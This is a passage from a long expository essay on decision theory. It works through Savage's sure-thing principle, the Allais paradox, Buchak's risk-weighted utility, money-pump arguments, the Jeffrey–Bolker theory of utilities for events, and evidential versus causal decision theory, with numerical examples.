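By step 1, the traveller prefers whichever lottery has the higher total. The total is linear in the probabilities because it is itself the probability of winning a single prize, found by adding the probabilities of the mutually exclusive ways of winning it. Step 4 also requires the traveller to care only about the overall chance of each prize, and not about whether the organiser draws once or twice, which might not be true of someone who enjoys suspense.

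An agent who ranks lotteries by their worst possible result violates continuity. For this agent, even a tiny chance of Amsterdam makes a lottery as bad as Amsterdam, so no mixture of Cardiff and Amsterdam matches Bangkok. The usual objection to continuity is that no chance of death, however small, is worth taking for $10, but the people who say this would probably accept the small risk of being killed while crossing a road to pick up a $10 note.

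### The sure-thing principle

Most decisions don't come with known probabilities. In 1954, the statistician Leonard Savage published a theorem that derives both probability and utility from preferences. He started with acts, each of which assigns a result to every possible state of the world. His central axiom, the sure-thing principle, says that if two acts have the same result unless some event E happens, the agent's preference between them should depend only on their results if E happens. Replacing the shared result with a different one should therefore leave the preference unchanged.

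Consider four bets on the parcel:

| Bet on | Early | Late | On time |
|---|---|---|---|
| Early | $10 | $0 | $0 |
| Late | $0 | $10 | $0 |
| Early or on time | $10 | $0 | $10 |
| Late or on time | $0 | $10 | $10 |

The bets on "early" and "late" both pay nothing if the parcel is on time. Changing that shared result to $10 turns them into bets on "early or on time" and "late or on time". By the sure-thing principle, a customer who prefers the bet on "early" to the one on "late" must also prefer the bet on "early or on time" to the one on "late or on time". If preferring a bet on one event means thinking that event more likely, this requirement is de Finetti's axiom for comparing events. Ellsberg's choosers violate the principle by reversing their preference when yellow changes from losing to winning.

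The argument depends on the columns being disjoint. If "on time" overlapped with "early", raising the prize for "on time" would also change what happens in the "early" column. Disjointness also makes the principle plausible as a rule about value. A tent is worth more with its poles, so its value depends on what else comes with it. But you never get the prize for an early parcel together with the prize for an on-time one, so it is hard to see how one could make the other more or less valuable. Independence is the same idea applied to the branches of a lottery.

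To get from comparisons to numbers, Savage assumed that agents can divide the states as finely as they like, for example by tossing a coin. Ten tosses of a fair coin have 1,024 equally likely sequences. If the customer would rather bet on "early" than on any 204 of these sequences, but would rather bet on any 205 of them than on "early", the customer's probability for "early" is between 204/1,024 and 205/1,024, or about 0.2. More tosses narrow the range. Savage's assumption also excludes the five-outcome ranking of Kraft, Pratt and Seidenberg, because extending that ranking to all these finer events would break one of his axioms.

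Once every event has a probability, each act with finitely many results works like a lottery, and the holiday method gives the utilities. The probabilities are unique, and the utilities are unique apart from the choice of zero and unit. The derivation also requires that the size of the prize not affect which event the agent prefers to bet on, that a result be equally good in every state, and that the agent rank every assignment of results to states, including acts that nobody could perform.

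The sure-thing principle also requires states whose probabilities don't depend on the choice. Suppose a smoker divides the future into "long life" and "short life", and gives "long life" a probability of 0.7 if they keep smoking and 0.9 if they quit. A long life may be equally good either way, but its value still matters to the choice because quitting makes it more likely. To apply Savage's theory, the smoker has to divide the possibilities differently, perhaps by how sensitive their body is to tobacco. The smoker must then know which states are independent of the choice before the theory has supplied any probabilities.

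### Starting from probability and utility

Theorems of this kind, called representation theorems, establish that an agent who obeys the axioms *can* be described as maximising expected utility. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy notes that other descriptions fit the same preferences. For example, suppose an agent's credences are the squares of Savage's probabilities, and the agent takes the square root of each credence before averaging. For a fair coin, this agent has a credence of 1/4 in heads and 1/4 in tails, but makes the same choices as an expected utility maximiser with credences of 1/2. The theorem alone therefore doesn't establish that the agent's real credences are the additive ones.

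Easwaran also objects that if probabilities and utilities only summarise someone's preferences, "maximise expected utility" gives that person no advice, since anyone who has such probabilities and utilities is already doing it. He therefore takes probability and utility as given and asks which preferences an agent with those attitudes should have. The accuracy argument can supply the additive probabilities, because it doesn't depend on preferences between gambles.

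Easwaran starts from dominance, the principle that an agent should prefer one act to another if its result is better in every state. Dominance leaves most pairs of acts unranked, so he adds rules about when an agent should be indifferent. The important one concerns trade-offs. He proposes that an agent should be indifferent to a change that lowers an act's utility by some amount in one set of states and raises it by the same amount in another, equally probable set.

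For a coin toss that pays 3 units on heads and nothing on tails, we can move 1.5 units from heads to tails. The toss is then as good as 1.5 units for certain, which dominates 1 unit for certain. The delivery takes a few more trades. "Late" has a probability of 0.3, so we first divide it into parts with probabilities of 0.2 and 0.1.

| | Early (0.2) | On time (0.5) | Late, larger part (0.2) | Late, smaller part (0.1) |
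|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original utilities | 10 | 6 | 0 | 0 |
| After moving 5 from "early" to the larger part of "late" | 5 | 6 | 5 | 0 |
| After moving 1 from each fifth of "on time" to the smaller part | 5 | 5 | 5 | 5 |

Each fifth of "on time" has a probability of 0.1, the same as the part of "late" that receives the unit. The delivery is therefore as good as a certain utility of 5, which is its expected utility. Easwaran proves that trade-offs and dominance together yield every strict preference of expected utility theory between acts on the same states, provided their utilities are bounded and events can be divided in this way.

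The rules also can't conflict in these cases. A trade-off leaves the probability-weighted total unchanged, while an act that dominates another has a higher total, so no chain of trade-offs can make an agent indifferent between an act and one that dominates it. Here we can prove that preferences are consistent, which representation theorems assume.

The trade-off rule is also the easiest part of the argument to resist. It assumes that differences in utility are meaningful before anyone considers a lottery, and Easwaran does not settle what makes them meaningful. It also treats a loss of 5 from the best result as cancelled by a gain of 5 in the worst. A cautious person may value the gain more without misjudging the size of either.

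### The Allais choices

In 1953 the French economist Maurice Allais described a case in which many people seem cautious in this way. Someone will draw one of 100 tickets at random, and you may choose what tickets 1 to 11 pay.

| | Ticket 1 | Tickets 2–11 | Tickets 12–100 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Safe | $1 million | $1 million | the same either way |
| Risky | $0 | $5 million | the same either way |

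If tickets 12 to 100 pay $1 million, Safe guarantees $1 million, and most people choose it. If tickets 12 to 100 pay nothing, Safe gives an 11% chance of $1 million and Risky gives a 10% chance of $5 million, and most people choose Risky.

No utility function fits both choices. Write u₀, u₁ and u₅ for the utilities of $0, $1 million and $5 million. Choosing Safe when the other tickets pay $1 million requires

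0.11u₁ + 0.89u₁ > 0.01u₀ + 0.10u₅ + 0.89u₁,

and subtracting 0.89u₁ from both sides leaves

0.11u₁ > 0.01u₀ + 0.10u₅.

Choosing Risky when the other tickets pay nothing requires

0.01u₀ + 0.10u₅ + 0.89u₀ > 0.11u₁ + 0.89u₀,

and subtracting 0.89u₀ leaves

0.01u₀ + 0.10u₅ > 0.11u₁,

which contradicts the earlier result. The terms that cancel are the shared results of tickets 12 to 100. Someone with the Allais preferences lets those tickets affect the ranking of Safe and Risky, although a person who draws one of them gets the same prize either way.

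A common explanation is regret. Drawing ticket 1 after turning down a guaranteed million would be much more painful than drawing it when you would probably have won nothing anyway. If so, "$0 with bitter regret" and "$0" are different outcomes with different utilities, and the contradiction disappears. Bradley and Stefánsson developed this idea in 2017 by letting the desirability of winning nothing depend on what would have happened if the agent had chosen differently. Their theory still values a prospect at the probability-weighted average of its outcomes. It is a reasonable account of people who feel such regret, but the worry about redescribing Ellsberg's outcomes also applies here, and someone could have the Allais preferences without expecting any regret.

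### Keeping the probabilities and giving up the average

Expected utility theory can represent risk aversion only by letting each extra unit of a good add less utility than the one before. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy describes two coffee drinkers who would both rather have one cup than a coin toss between none and two. One can't tolerate a second cup, while the other would enjoy it as much as the first but wants to be sure of having some coffee. To represent either person's preference, the theory has to assign the second cup less utility than the first, which is false of the person who would enjoy both equally.

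The economist Matthew Rabin showed in 2000 that this way of modelling caution has absurd consequences. Suppose someone with diminishing utility for money would, at any level of wealth, refuse an even chance of losing $100 or gaining $110. The next $110 then adds no more utility than the last $100 did, so its dollars are worth, on average, at most 10/11 as much. The same holds at every higher level of wealth, so each further $110 is worth at most 10/11 of the $110 before it, and all possible gains together are worth at most 11 times as much as the next $110. In the other direction, each further $110 lost takes away at least 11/10 as much utility as the $110 before it, so losing $1,000 takes away nearly 15 times as much utility as the next $110 would add. This person must therefore refuse an even chance of losing $1,000 or winning *any* amount of money.

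In 2013 the philosopher Lara Buchak proposed risk-weighted expected utility, which can represent the cautious coffee drinker directly. Her agents have a utility function, ordinary additive probabilities and a risk function r, which rises from r(0) = 0 to r(1) = 1 and sets how much weight an agent gives to a benefit that is not certain. The agent values a gamble by starting with the utility of its worst result, which it is sure to get or exceed. For each step up to a better result, it adds the increase in utility times r(p), where p is the probability of doing at least that well. If r(p) = p, the total is the ordinary expected utility. A cautious agent might have r(p) = p², which gives a 0.5 chance of a benefit a weight of only 0.25.

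Let the utilities of $0, $1 million and $5 million be 0, 1 and 2. When the other 89 tickets pay $1 million, Risky has a 0.99 chance of paying at least $1 million and a 0.10 chance of paying $5 million, so its value is 0 + 0.99² × 1 + 0.10² × 1 = 0.9901.

| Tickets 12–100 pay | Rule | Safe | Risky |
|---|---|---|---|
| $1 million | Expected utility | 1 | 1.09 |
| $1 million | Risk-weighted, r(p) = p² | 1 | 0.9901 |
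| $0 | Expected utility | 0.11 | 0.20 |
| $0 | Risk-weighted, r(p) = p² | 0.0121 | 0.02 |

The risk-weighted values match the Allais preferences. The chance of $5 million instead of $1 million on tickets 2 to 11 adds 0.01 to the value of Risky in both cases. Winning nothing instead of $1 million on ticket 1 lowers it by 1 − 0.99² = 0.0199 when every other ticket wins at least $1 million, but by only 0.11² − 0.10² = 0.0021 when most tickets win nothing. The probability of this loss is 0.01 in both cases, but the agent gives it more weight when it takes away a guarantee.

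The Choquet theory for Ellsberg's urn used a non-additive measure of events, but Buchak's representation theorem yields a unique additive probability, so additive credences and the averaging of utilities are separate requirements. Her agents reject Easwaran's trade-offs. With r(p) = p², for example, a coin toss that pays 3 units on heads and nothing on tails is worth 0.75, but moving 1.5 units from heads to tails raises its value to 1.5. Easwaran suspects that a modified trade-off rule could accommodate her theory.

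Buchak's theory has the odd consequence that a random choice between two prospects can be worth less than either of them, which is impossible under the averaging rule. With the same risk function, an even chance of a utility of 1 or 0 is worth 0.25, the same as a certain utility of 0.25. Suppose a separate fair coin decides which of the two the agent gets. The agent then has a 0.75 chance of at least 0.25 and a 0.25 chance of 1, so the mixture is worth 0.75² × 0.25 + 0.25² × 0.75 = 0.1875. In 2024, Bottomley and Williamson defended a rival theory that allows for risk aversion without this consequence.

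### A money pump against violating independence

Gustafsson (2022) argues in *Money-Pump Arguments* that completeness, transitivity and independence can each be defended with a money pump, and continuity with something close to one. A pump for independence works because the agent's ranking changes when one branch of a lottery drops out.

Suppose the cautious agent above, with r(p) = p², owns Risky, and tickets 12 to 100 pay $1 million. A trader offers to exchange Risky for Safe, charging a fee that lowers the utility of every prize by 0.005. The trader will then reveal whether the winning ticket is among the first 11 and, if it is, offer to swap Safe back for Risky at no charge.

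- **Keep Risky.** The value is 0.9901.
- **Pay the fee for Safe.** If the agent holds on to Safe, the value is 1 − 0.005 = 0.995.
  - *Tickets 12–100 (probability 0.89):* the agent receives $1 million less the fee.
  - *Tickets 1–11 (probability 0.11):* the agent chooses again.
    - **Keep Safe.** The value is 0.995.
    - **Swap back to Risky.** The agent now has a 10/11 chance of $5 million, so the value is (10/11)² × 2 − 0.005, about 1.648.

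At the start, 0.995 is better than 0.9901, so the agent pays the fee to swap Risky away. If the winning ticket turns out to be among the first 11, 1.648 is better than 0.995, so the agent swaps back. Whichever ticket wins, the agent ends up with what Risky would have paid, less the fee.

An agent who obeys independence can't be exploited in this way. Tickets 12 to 100 pay the same under Safe and Risky, so they don't affect the agent's ranking of the two at the start, and removing them later doesn't change it. With the same utilities, an expected-utility maximiser prefers Risky throughout and never pays.

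One way to avoid paying the fee is sophisticated choice, which means predicting one's later choices and planning around them. A sophisticated agent sees that it would swap back and that the fee would buy nothing, so it keeps Risky. But a trader can exploit a sophisticated agent too. Suppose the agent starts with Safe and knows that it will be offered a free swap to Risky if the ticket is among the first 11. It predicts that it will accept, which makes its position worth only 0.9901, so it will pay 0.005 to have the offer cancelled. That leaves it with 0.995. It could have had the million for free by refusing both the cancellation and the swap.

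For the same reason, this agent would pay not to learn whether the ticket is among the first 11, if it could swap afterwards. The statistician I. J. Good proved in 1967 that someone who maximises expected utility and updates their probabilities in the standard way never expects to do worse by looking at free evidence before deciding.

A defender can compare the cautious agent, who pays to restrict its later choices, to Ulysses, who sensibly had himself tied to the mast because he knew he would want to stay with the sirens. But Ulysses expected the song to change what he wanted, whereas the agent keeps the same utilities and risk function throughout and only learns something true about the ticket.

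The other escape is resolute choice, in which the agent makes a plan at the start and sticks to it. A resolute agent who starts with Safe plans to refuse the swap, refuses it, and keeps the million without paying for anything, so both traders fail. But when it refuses, the agent would prefer Risky if it considered only what it can still get. It refuses because of 89 tickets that can no longer win, whereas someone with the same preferences who was simply handed a million and offered the same swap would accept it.

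Gustafsson argues against resolute choice, which is ruled out by decision-tree separability, the assumption that whether an option is rational depends only on the parts of the tree that the agent can still reach. The forum post *Money pump arguments assume memoryless agents* describes this assumption as very restrictive. It is close to independence itself, since under both, what happens in one branch should not affect a choice in another. A defender of the Allais preferences can therefore reject the two together, but must then let prizes that are already out of reach influence present choices. The pump is more effective against people who let the 89 tickets matter when choosing in advance but ignore them once they are out of reach, because it shows that they will sometimes pay for what they could have had for nothing.

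## Can utility be assigned to events directly, without a utility function over complete worlds?

The theorems of von Neumann and Morgenstern and of Savage derive the value of a gamble from its possible results. But most results, like the swim in Broome's example, leave something uncertain. A result that left nothing uncertain would have to be a complete possible world, and nobody can consult a list of those.

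Jeffrey avoided this problem in his 1965 book *The Logic of Decision* by assigning both probability and utility to events. A customer can then judge how welcome the news of a late parcel would be without first valuing every possible history of the world in which it is late. The mathematician Ethan Bolker proved the theorem behind this approach in *Functions resembling quotients of measures* (1966), and stated it for decision theorists in *A Simultaneous Axiomatization of Utility and Subjective Probability* (1967).

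### The events and the axioms

The events form a Boolean algebra, which means that if A and B belong to the collection, so do "not A", "A or B" and "A and B". The collection includes an event T that must happen and an event F that cannot. The agent ranks every event except F.

The theorem needs two further assumptions about the algebra. It must be *complete*, meaning that it contains "A₁ or A₂ or …" for any disjoint events, even infinitely many. (This has nothing to do with complete preferences.) It must also be *atomless*, meaning that every event except F contains a narrower event that is also not F. For example, "late" contains "late and by road", which contains "late, by road and in the rain", and so on without end. The algebra therefore has no event that is true in only one possible world, since such an event would contain nothing narrower except F. Regions of a map are similar, if we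 ignore differences that have no area, because you can keep cutting a region into smaller ones without ever reaching a single point.

Write A ≻ B if the agent prefers A to B, A ~ B if the agent is indifferent, and A ≽ B if either holds. The axioms are:

- **Ordering:** the agent can compare any two events, and the comparisons are transitive. For all A, B and C, either A ≽ B or B ≽ A, and if A ≽ B and B ≽ C, then A ≽ C.
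- **Averaging:** "A or B" ranks between A and B. For disjoint A and B, if A ≻ B, then A ≻ (A or B) ≻ B, and if A ~ B, then A ~ (A or B) ~ B.
- **Impartiality:** if two equally good events have the same effect when joined to one other event, they have the same effect when joined to any other. For disjoint A, B and C, if A ~ B but not A ~ C, and (A or C) ~ (B or C), then (A or D) ~ (B or D) for every D disjoint from A and B.
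- **Continuity:** a ranking doesn't jump when events grow or shrink towards a limit. If A₁, A₂, … steadily grow or shrink to A, and B ≻ A ≻ C, then B ≻ Aₙ ≻ C for every large enough n.

Bolker's existence theorem concerns any preferences that satisfy these axioms on a complete, atomless Boolean algebra. It establishes that there are a probability P and a signed measure V such that

A ≽ B if and only if V(A)/P(A) ≥ V(B)/P(B).

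A signed measure V is additive over disjoint events, as a probability P is, but it can be negative and doesn't have to total one. The utility of an event A is the ratio U(A) = V(A)/P(A).

In the delivery example, we found V by multiplying probability by utility. Here the preferences yield P and V together, and utility comes from dividing one by the other. Because P and V both add, U must average. (More than one pair of P and V can fit the same preferences, as the uniqueness theorem in the next section explains.)

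Complete worlds are easy to reintroduce mathematically. Samet and Schmeidler (2022), in *Desirability relations in Savage's model of decision making*, note that every Boolean algebra has the same structure as some algebra of sets. One can therefore treat events as sets of worlds and define each world's utility as the derivative of V with respect to P, which is like finding a metal's density at a point by weighing smaller and smaller pieces around it. So Jeffrey and Bolker show that an agent can have coherent utilities for events without using a utility function over worlds, not that no such function exists.

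### What averaging requires

Averaging resembles the independence axiom for lotteries, but Broome points out that it is much weaker. Independence applies to mixtures in any proportion, so the customer has to rank every lottery from "early with probability 0.9, otherwise late" to "early with probability 0.01, otherwise late". For averaging, the customer only has to rank "early or late", using the probabilities they already give the two events. With probabilities of 0.2 and 0.3, "early or late" is worth (2 + 0)/0.5 = 4. The averaging axiom by itself requires only that "early or late" rank between "early" and "late", which any positive weights would ensure.

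This doesn't make the theory as a whole more tolerant of unusual attitudes to risk, because averaging already excludes the cautious agent from the previous section, who thought a coin toss between two equally good prospects was worse than either. "Heads, and I get the first prospect" and "tails, and I get the second" are disjoint events. If the agent finds them equally good, averaging requires "one or the other" to be equally good too.

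Averaging also rules out possible events with probability zero. Suppose the customer gives "a meteorite destroys the parcel" a probability of zero but would rather have the parcel early. By the averaging formula, "early or destroyed" is worth the same as "early", because destruction gets zero weight in the average. But the axiom requires "early or destroyed" to be strictly worse than "early".

Bolker responded by leaving events of probability zero out of the algebra. Broome observes that this may be acceptable for one person, but is a substantive assumption when several people rank the same events, because they must all agree on which events have probability zero.

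### Working out which event is likelier

The point of the impartiality axiom is easier to see with numbers. Suppose exactly one of four couriers will bring a parcel.

| Courier | Probability P | Utility U | Value measure V |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | 0.2 | 1 | 0.2 |
| B | 0.4 | 1 | 0.4 |
| C | 0.2 | 5 | 1.0 |
| D | 0.2 | −1 | −0.2 |

An observer who doesn't know these numbers wants to find out whether the customer thinks A or B is more likely. The customer is indifferent between A and B, so asking which one they prefer doesn't help. But the observer can ask which of two less specific pieces of news the customer would prefer.

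| News | Utility |
|---|---|
| A or C | (0.2 + 1.0)/0.4 = 3 |
| B or C | (0.4 + 1.0)/0.6 ≈ 2.33 |
| A or D | (0.2 − 0.2)/0.4 = 0 |
| B or D | (0.4 − 0.2)/0.6 ≈ 0.33 |

C is the best courier. The customer prefers "A or C" to "B or C" because B is more likely than A and so leaves C a smaller share of the probability. D is the worst courier, so the customer prefers "B or D" to "A or D", because B leaves D a smaller share too. The customer chooses the option with A in the first case and the option with B in the second, but both preferences show that the customer thinks B is more likely than A.

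More generally, if A has utility u and C has utility c, then

U(A or C) − u = (c − u) × P(C)/[P(A) + P(C)].

The more likely A is, the closer the utility of "A or C" is to the utility of A. So if A and B have the same utility and the same probability, combining either one with C must give the same utility. For example, if B's probability were also 0.2, "B or C" would be worth 3 and "B or D" would be worth 0, the same as "A or C" and "A or D".

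Impartiality guarantees that if the observer finds A and B equally likely by joining them to C, joining them to D will give the same answer. Samet and Schmeidler use a similar axiom, Persistency, to define "more likely" in terms of an agent's preferences between events.

Broome finds the axiom unsatisfactory because this explanation depends on expected utility theory. The test detects equal probability only because the utility of "A or C" is a probability-weighted average, which the theorem was supposed to establish.

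Broome thinks Savage's approach has the same problem. We can explain why an agent's bets reveal what the agent thinks likely, whatever the size of the prize, only if we assume that a bet's value is a weighted average.

The complaint matters most to someone who hopes to justify averaging by deriving it from preferences. Someone who follows Easwaran and takes probabilities as given can instead adopt the averaging formula as an axiom. A comment published with a recent post on the theory, *Subjective Naturalism in Decision Theory*, recommends this and describes Bolker's theorem as unnecessary. This approach is simpler, but it gives a critic who doubts the formula no reason to accept it.

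### Averaging without impartiality

Bolker also investigated what remains if we drop impartiality. Bolker, in *An Existence Theorem for The Logic of Decision*, defines a function that he names after Jeffrey. For any number x and event A, let

J(x, A) = xP(A) − V(A).

J compares A with an equally probable event worth x. It is zero when x equals U(A), negative when A is worth more than x, and positive when A is worth less. J is additive over disjoint events when x is fixed, and it increases with x when the event is fixed.

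Those two properties imply averaging. Suppose A is worth more than B. J for "A or B" is the sum of J for A and J for B. At x = U(A), J is zero for A and positive for B, so the sum is positive. At x = U(B), J is negative for A and zero for B, so the sum is negative. The sum must therefore be zero at some x between U(B) and U(A), and that x is the utility of "A or B".

Bolker also proved the converse, that any ranking satisfying averaging and some continuity conditions comes from a function with these two properties. Without impartiality, though, the function doesn't have to take the form xP(A) − V(A), and it may not be based on a single probability.

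In the example of the four couriers, suppose that B, C and D each have a weight of 0.2, while A's weight depends on the comparison and is 0.2 when x is above 1 and 0.4 when x is below 1. A and B are still worth 1 each.

- **Joined to C:** the utility of "A or C" solves 0.2(x − 1) + 0.2(x − 5) = 0, so it is 3. The same equation holds for "B or C".
- **Joined to D:** the utility of "A or D" solves 0.4(x − 1) + 0.2(x + 1) = 0, so it is 1/3. For "B or D", the weight of 0.4 becomes 0.2, and the utility is 0.

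This agent's preferences satisfy averaging, but A and B seem equally likely when each is joined to C, while A seems more likely than B when each is joined to D. Their apparent relative probability therefore depends on the event they are joined to, much as the Choquet weights for Ellsberg's urn depended on how an outcome ranked among the others.

In Bolker's description, impartiality holds exactly when every J(x, ·) is a combination of the same two measures, so that the J(x, ·) together span a two-dimensional space. The example above needs a third measure for A's extra weight. Bolker challenges decision theorists to find interesting three-dimensional cases and a condition on preferences that would pick them out.

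In *The Logic of Decision*, his slides for a symposium in Jeffrey's honour, Bolker (1998) compares impartiality to the parallel postulate, which separates Euclid's geometry from non-Euclidean geometries. He also calls impartiality a "thin disguise for fair coins and arbitrary gambles". With a fair coin, an observer can test directly whether an agent thinks an event is as likely as heads. Jeffrey's theory doesn't use such gambles, but it needs impartiality to recover some of the same information.

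### Acts that nobody could perform

With three states and three results, an agent in Savage's theory has to rank 3³ = 27 acts, even if it has only two real options. Many of the others may be impossible. If one state is "rain" and one result is "a walk in the sunshine", some act has to produce a walk in the sunshine when it rains. Broome's example is a gamble that gives fine weather tomorrow if a coin lands heads, which a person has to rank by imagining that coins control the weather.

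In Jeffrey's theory, "fine tomorrow or heads" is an event, and both parts keep the probabilities the person already gives them, so the person doesn't have to imagine events having different causes. Jeffrey considered this the theory's main advantage.

Herrmann, Mohseni and ben_levinstein (2025) turn this advantage into a general standard in *Subjective Naturalism in Decision Theory*. They want a theory to treat the agent as part of the world it has beliefs about, and propose two conditions. *Richness* requires the theory to include every proposition the agent can meaningfully consider, including propositions about itself. *Austerity* requires it to include only events the agent thinks are genuinely possible.

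On their account, Savage's theory fails both. It gives probabilities to states but not to acts, so the walker has no credence in "I will take the umbrella", and it requires the agent to rank acts that nobody could perform. In the Jeffrey–Bolker theory, "I will take the umbrella" is an event and has a probability like any other, and the algebra can leave out impossible connections between coins and weather.

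One reader of the post replied that Savage's theory can also satisfy richness if we stretch the meanings of "state", "act" and "consequence". That seems right, and Samet and Schmeidler's model, described below, does something similar. Austerity is harder for Savage's theory to satisfy, because his proof uses the full set of acts.

The Jeffrey–Bolker theory removes impossible gambles, but its atomless algebra contains infinitely many ever more specific events, and the agent has to rank them all. Bradley (2015), in *Decision Theory with a Human Face*, objects that theories of this kind assume agents who know every logical truth and have an opinion about everything. He still bases his own theory on Jeffrey–Bolker, extending it to agents with limited awareness and imprecise opinions. He also derives the theories of von Neumann and Savage within the extended framework by adding special assumptions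 about the objects of choice, which makes gambles an optional addition to a theory of events.

Austerity also makes it awkward to reason about what might have been. An agent certain it won't enter a room gives that event probability zero, so the event has no place in its ranking. Yet someone who chooses the empty room when the other holds $100 can sensibly think "I should have gone into the other room". According to a reply in the discussion of the post, this thought may often be useful because it concerns the future, since learning where the money was helps with the next choice if the agent will face similar pairs of rooms. The same reply notes that not every such thought can be reinterpreted this way.

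### States that include their consequences

Samet and Schmeidler keep Savage's states and consequences but let the agent rank events, as Jeffrey does. To make this possible, they use *comprehensive* states, each of which specifies a consequence.

In their example, Eve has submitted a paper to a journal. The only consequences that matter to her are acceptance, a request for revision and rejection. Since she has already chosen the journal, each state of the world determines which of these will happen. Eve can also care about events that are not consequences, such as whether Alice or Bob will be the editor.

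Suppose acceptance has a utility of 10, revision 6 and rejection 0. If Alice is the editor, the probabilities of these results are 0.3, 0.4 and 0.3, so the event is worth 3 + 2.4 + 0 = 5.4. If Bob is the editor, they are 0.1, 0.4 and 0.5, so the event is worth 3.4. Eve therefore hopes Alice is the editor, but only because the paper's chances are better with her.

An observer can tell from Eve's ranking which events are consequences. Eve ranks "the paper is accepted" exactly as high as "the paper is accepted and Alice handles it", and adding any other detail consistent with acceptance doesn't change the utility either. "Alice handles the paper" is not a consequence, because adding "and asks for a revision" raises its utility from 5.4 to 6. Samet and Schmeidler define a consequence, roughly, as the largest event whose utility stays the same however much detail we add. In Savage's theory, someone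 has to guess what the consequences are before the analysis begins.

This result also qualifies Broome's claim that in an atomless algebra, every event's utility depends on judgements of probability, because every event divides into parts. If an event's parts are all equally good, their probabilities make no difference to its utility. The axioms allow such events but don't require any.

Comprehensive states are also useful when several agents reason about each other. In Savage's example, a cook must decide whether to add a sixth egg, which may be rotten, to an omelette. Samet and Schmeidler add a seller who chose whether to sell the cook a good egg or a rotten one. Each agent's states must include the other's act. To reason about each other's beliefs, they need a single set of states that includes both acts and hence the consequences.

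Choices rarely reveal how an agent ranks events, which is a difficulty for both Jeffrey and this compromise. Eve can't choose her editor, so an observer has to ask her. Samet and Schmeidler accept that such reports are only somewhat reliable. But they point out that Savage's preferences over acts are mostly hypothetical too, since nobody can offer a person every possible pair of acts.

### A button that someone must eventually push

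In 2020, the researcher Abram Demski gave a different reason for starting with events. *An Orthodox Case Against Utility Functions* argues against what he calls "reductive utility". On this view, the possible worlds are the possible physical configurations of the universe, a rational agent has a utility function that assigns each world a number, and that function is computable.

Demski objects that people don't have preferences about configurations of particles. If an agent cares about beauty, a utility function over physical worlds must contain a procedure for finding beauty in a list of particle positions. In the Jeffrey–Bolker theory, an agent can have beliefs and preferences about tables, people and quarks without having to define one in terms of another.

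His argument against computability uses a simple preference whose utility function isn't computable. An agent gets a utility of 10 if it pushes a button on any day, and −10 if it never does. We can write a world as an endless string of digits, with 1 for the day of the push and 0 for every other day. To calculate a world's utility, a program has to read the string until it finds a 1, so it never stops if the button is never pushed. It can't give an approximate answer either, because after any finite number of zeros, the utility could still be 10 or −10.

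The agent can still calculate the expected utility of events. In Demski's example, it starts with a probability of 1/2 that it will never push the button and a probability of 1/2ᵗ⁺¹ that it will do so on day t. The probabilities for the individual days add up to the other 1/2. After n days without a push, the remaining days have a total probability of 1/2ⁿ⁺¹, so the probability that the agent will ever push the button is

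(1/2ⁿ⁺¹)/(1/2ⁿ⁺¹ + 1/2) = 1/(1 + 2ⁿ).

| Days without a push | Probability of ever pushing | Expected utility |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1/2 | 0 |
| 1 | 1/3 | −3.33 |
| 2 | 1/5 | −6 |
| 3 | 1/9 | −7.78 |

The event "I push the button today" has utility 10, so the agent would push the button at once. It can work this out without calculating the utility of any complete world.

Demski's preferred theory replaces the Jeffrey–Bolker axioms with logical induction, a method for revising beliefs about mathematical and other claims that may be too hard to settle. The agent can revise its expectations in any way that doesn't make it too easy to exploit with a Dutch book. He admits that this doesn't fully prevent procrastination. If there is some benefit in waiting, such an agent could put off pushing the button forever while always coherently believing that it will push it later.

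In a review published with the essay, the reviewer agrees that defining preferences in terms of physics is a problem, but thinks the Jeffrey–Bolker theory only hints at a solution. A full solution would have to specify the language in which the agent describes events and how it revises their utilities when it learns something. The reviewer adds that another approach, infra-Bayesian physicalism, addresses the problem while keeping a utility function.

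The reviewer also gives a version of the button example in which expectations are no easier to compute than utilities. Suppose a computer program is chosen at random, and the button is pushed on day n if the program stops after n steps. We can calculate the probability of any finite sequence of days by running programs for that long. But the probability that the button is ever pushed is the probability that a random program eventually stops, which no algorithm can calculate. The expected utility is 20 times this probability, minus 10, so no algorithm can calculate it either.

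The two examples are compatible. Demski's shows that agents don't always need a computable utility function over worlds, because the agent in it handles a preference well without one. The reviewer's shows that assigning utility to events instead of worlds doesn't make every preference manageable. The case for events is therefore stronger as an account of what agents have preferences about than as a way of making utility easier to calculate.

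### Good news and good decisions

The Jeffrey–Bolker theory treats an agent's own acts as events, so they have utilities too. It doesn't follow that the agent should choose the act with the highest utility. That rule is called evidential decision theory, and Broome uses a case from the philosopher David Lewis to show what is wrong with it.

You and your twin must each choose, separately, whether to act nice or nasty. The table gives your benefit.

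| | Twin acts nice | Twin acts nasty |
|---|---|---|
| You act nice | 5 | 0 |
| You act nasty | 7 | 1 |

You care only about yourself, but you know that you and your twin think alike. Suppose that, whatever you do, there is a 0.9 probability that your twin does the same. The utility of acting nice is then 0.9 × 5 + 0.1 × 0 = 4.5, and the utility of acting nasty is 0.9 × 1 + 0.1 × 7 = 1.6. Acting nice has the higher utility whenever the probability of a match is above 7/11.

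Yet nothing you do affects your twin. Acting nasty gets you 7 instead of 5 if your twin acts nice, and 1 instead of 0 if your twin acts nasty. Most people who have considered the case conclude that a self-interested person should act nasty. On this view, the evidential rule wrongly treats acting nice as if it caused your twin to act nice, when it is only a sign that your twin will.

In causal decision theory, an agent should weigh results by what its act would bring about. Your act doesn't influence your twin's, so the probability q that your twin acts nice must be the same in both calculations. Acting nice is worth 5q, and acting nasty is worth 7q + (1 − q) = 1 + 6q, which is higher by 1 + q whatever q is. Acting nasty is also better in Savage's theory if we treat your twin's acts as the states.

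Philosophers who defend acting nice can point out that pairs of twins who do so usually get 5 each, while pairs who act nasty usually get 1. A causal theorist can reply that someone whose twin acted nice would have done even better by acting nasty. They disagree about whether an agent should judge an act by how well people who choose it tend to do or by the difference the act itself makes.

Utilities of events can't settle whether the smoker from the previous section should quit. The smoker is more likely to have a long life if they quit, which is a good reason to quit if smoking shortens lives. But suppose that smoking is harmless, and that an inherited trait causes both the habit and early death. Quitting would then do no good, although the conditional probabilities and the utilities of "I smoke" and "I quit" could be exactly the same as before.

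This objection applies to a rule for choosing, which the Jeffrey–Bolker theory doesn't have to include. Herrmann and colleagues distinguish a framework, which represents an agent's beliefs and preferences, from a decision rule, which selects an act. Within the same framework, a causal theorist can replace the ordinary conditional probabilities with probabilities of what would happen if the agent intervened. Bradley derives one version of causal decision theory this way.

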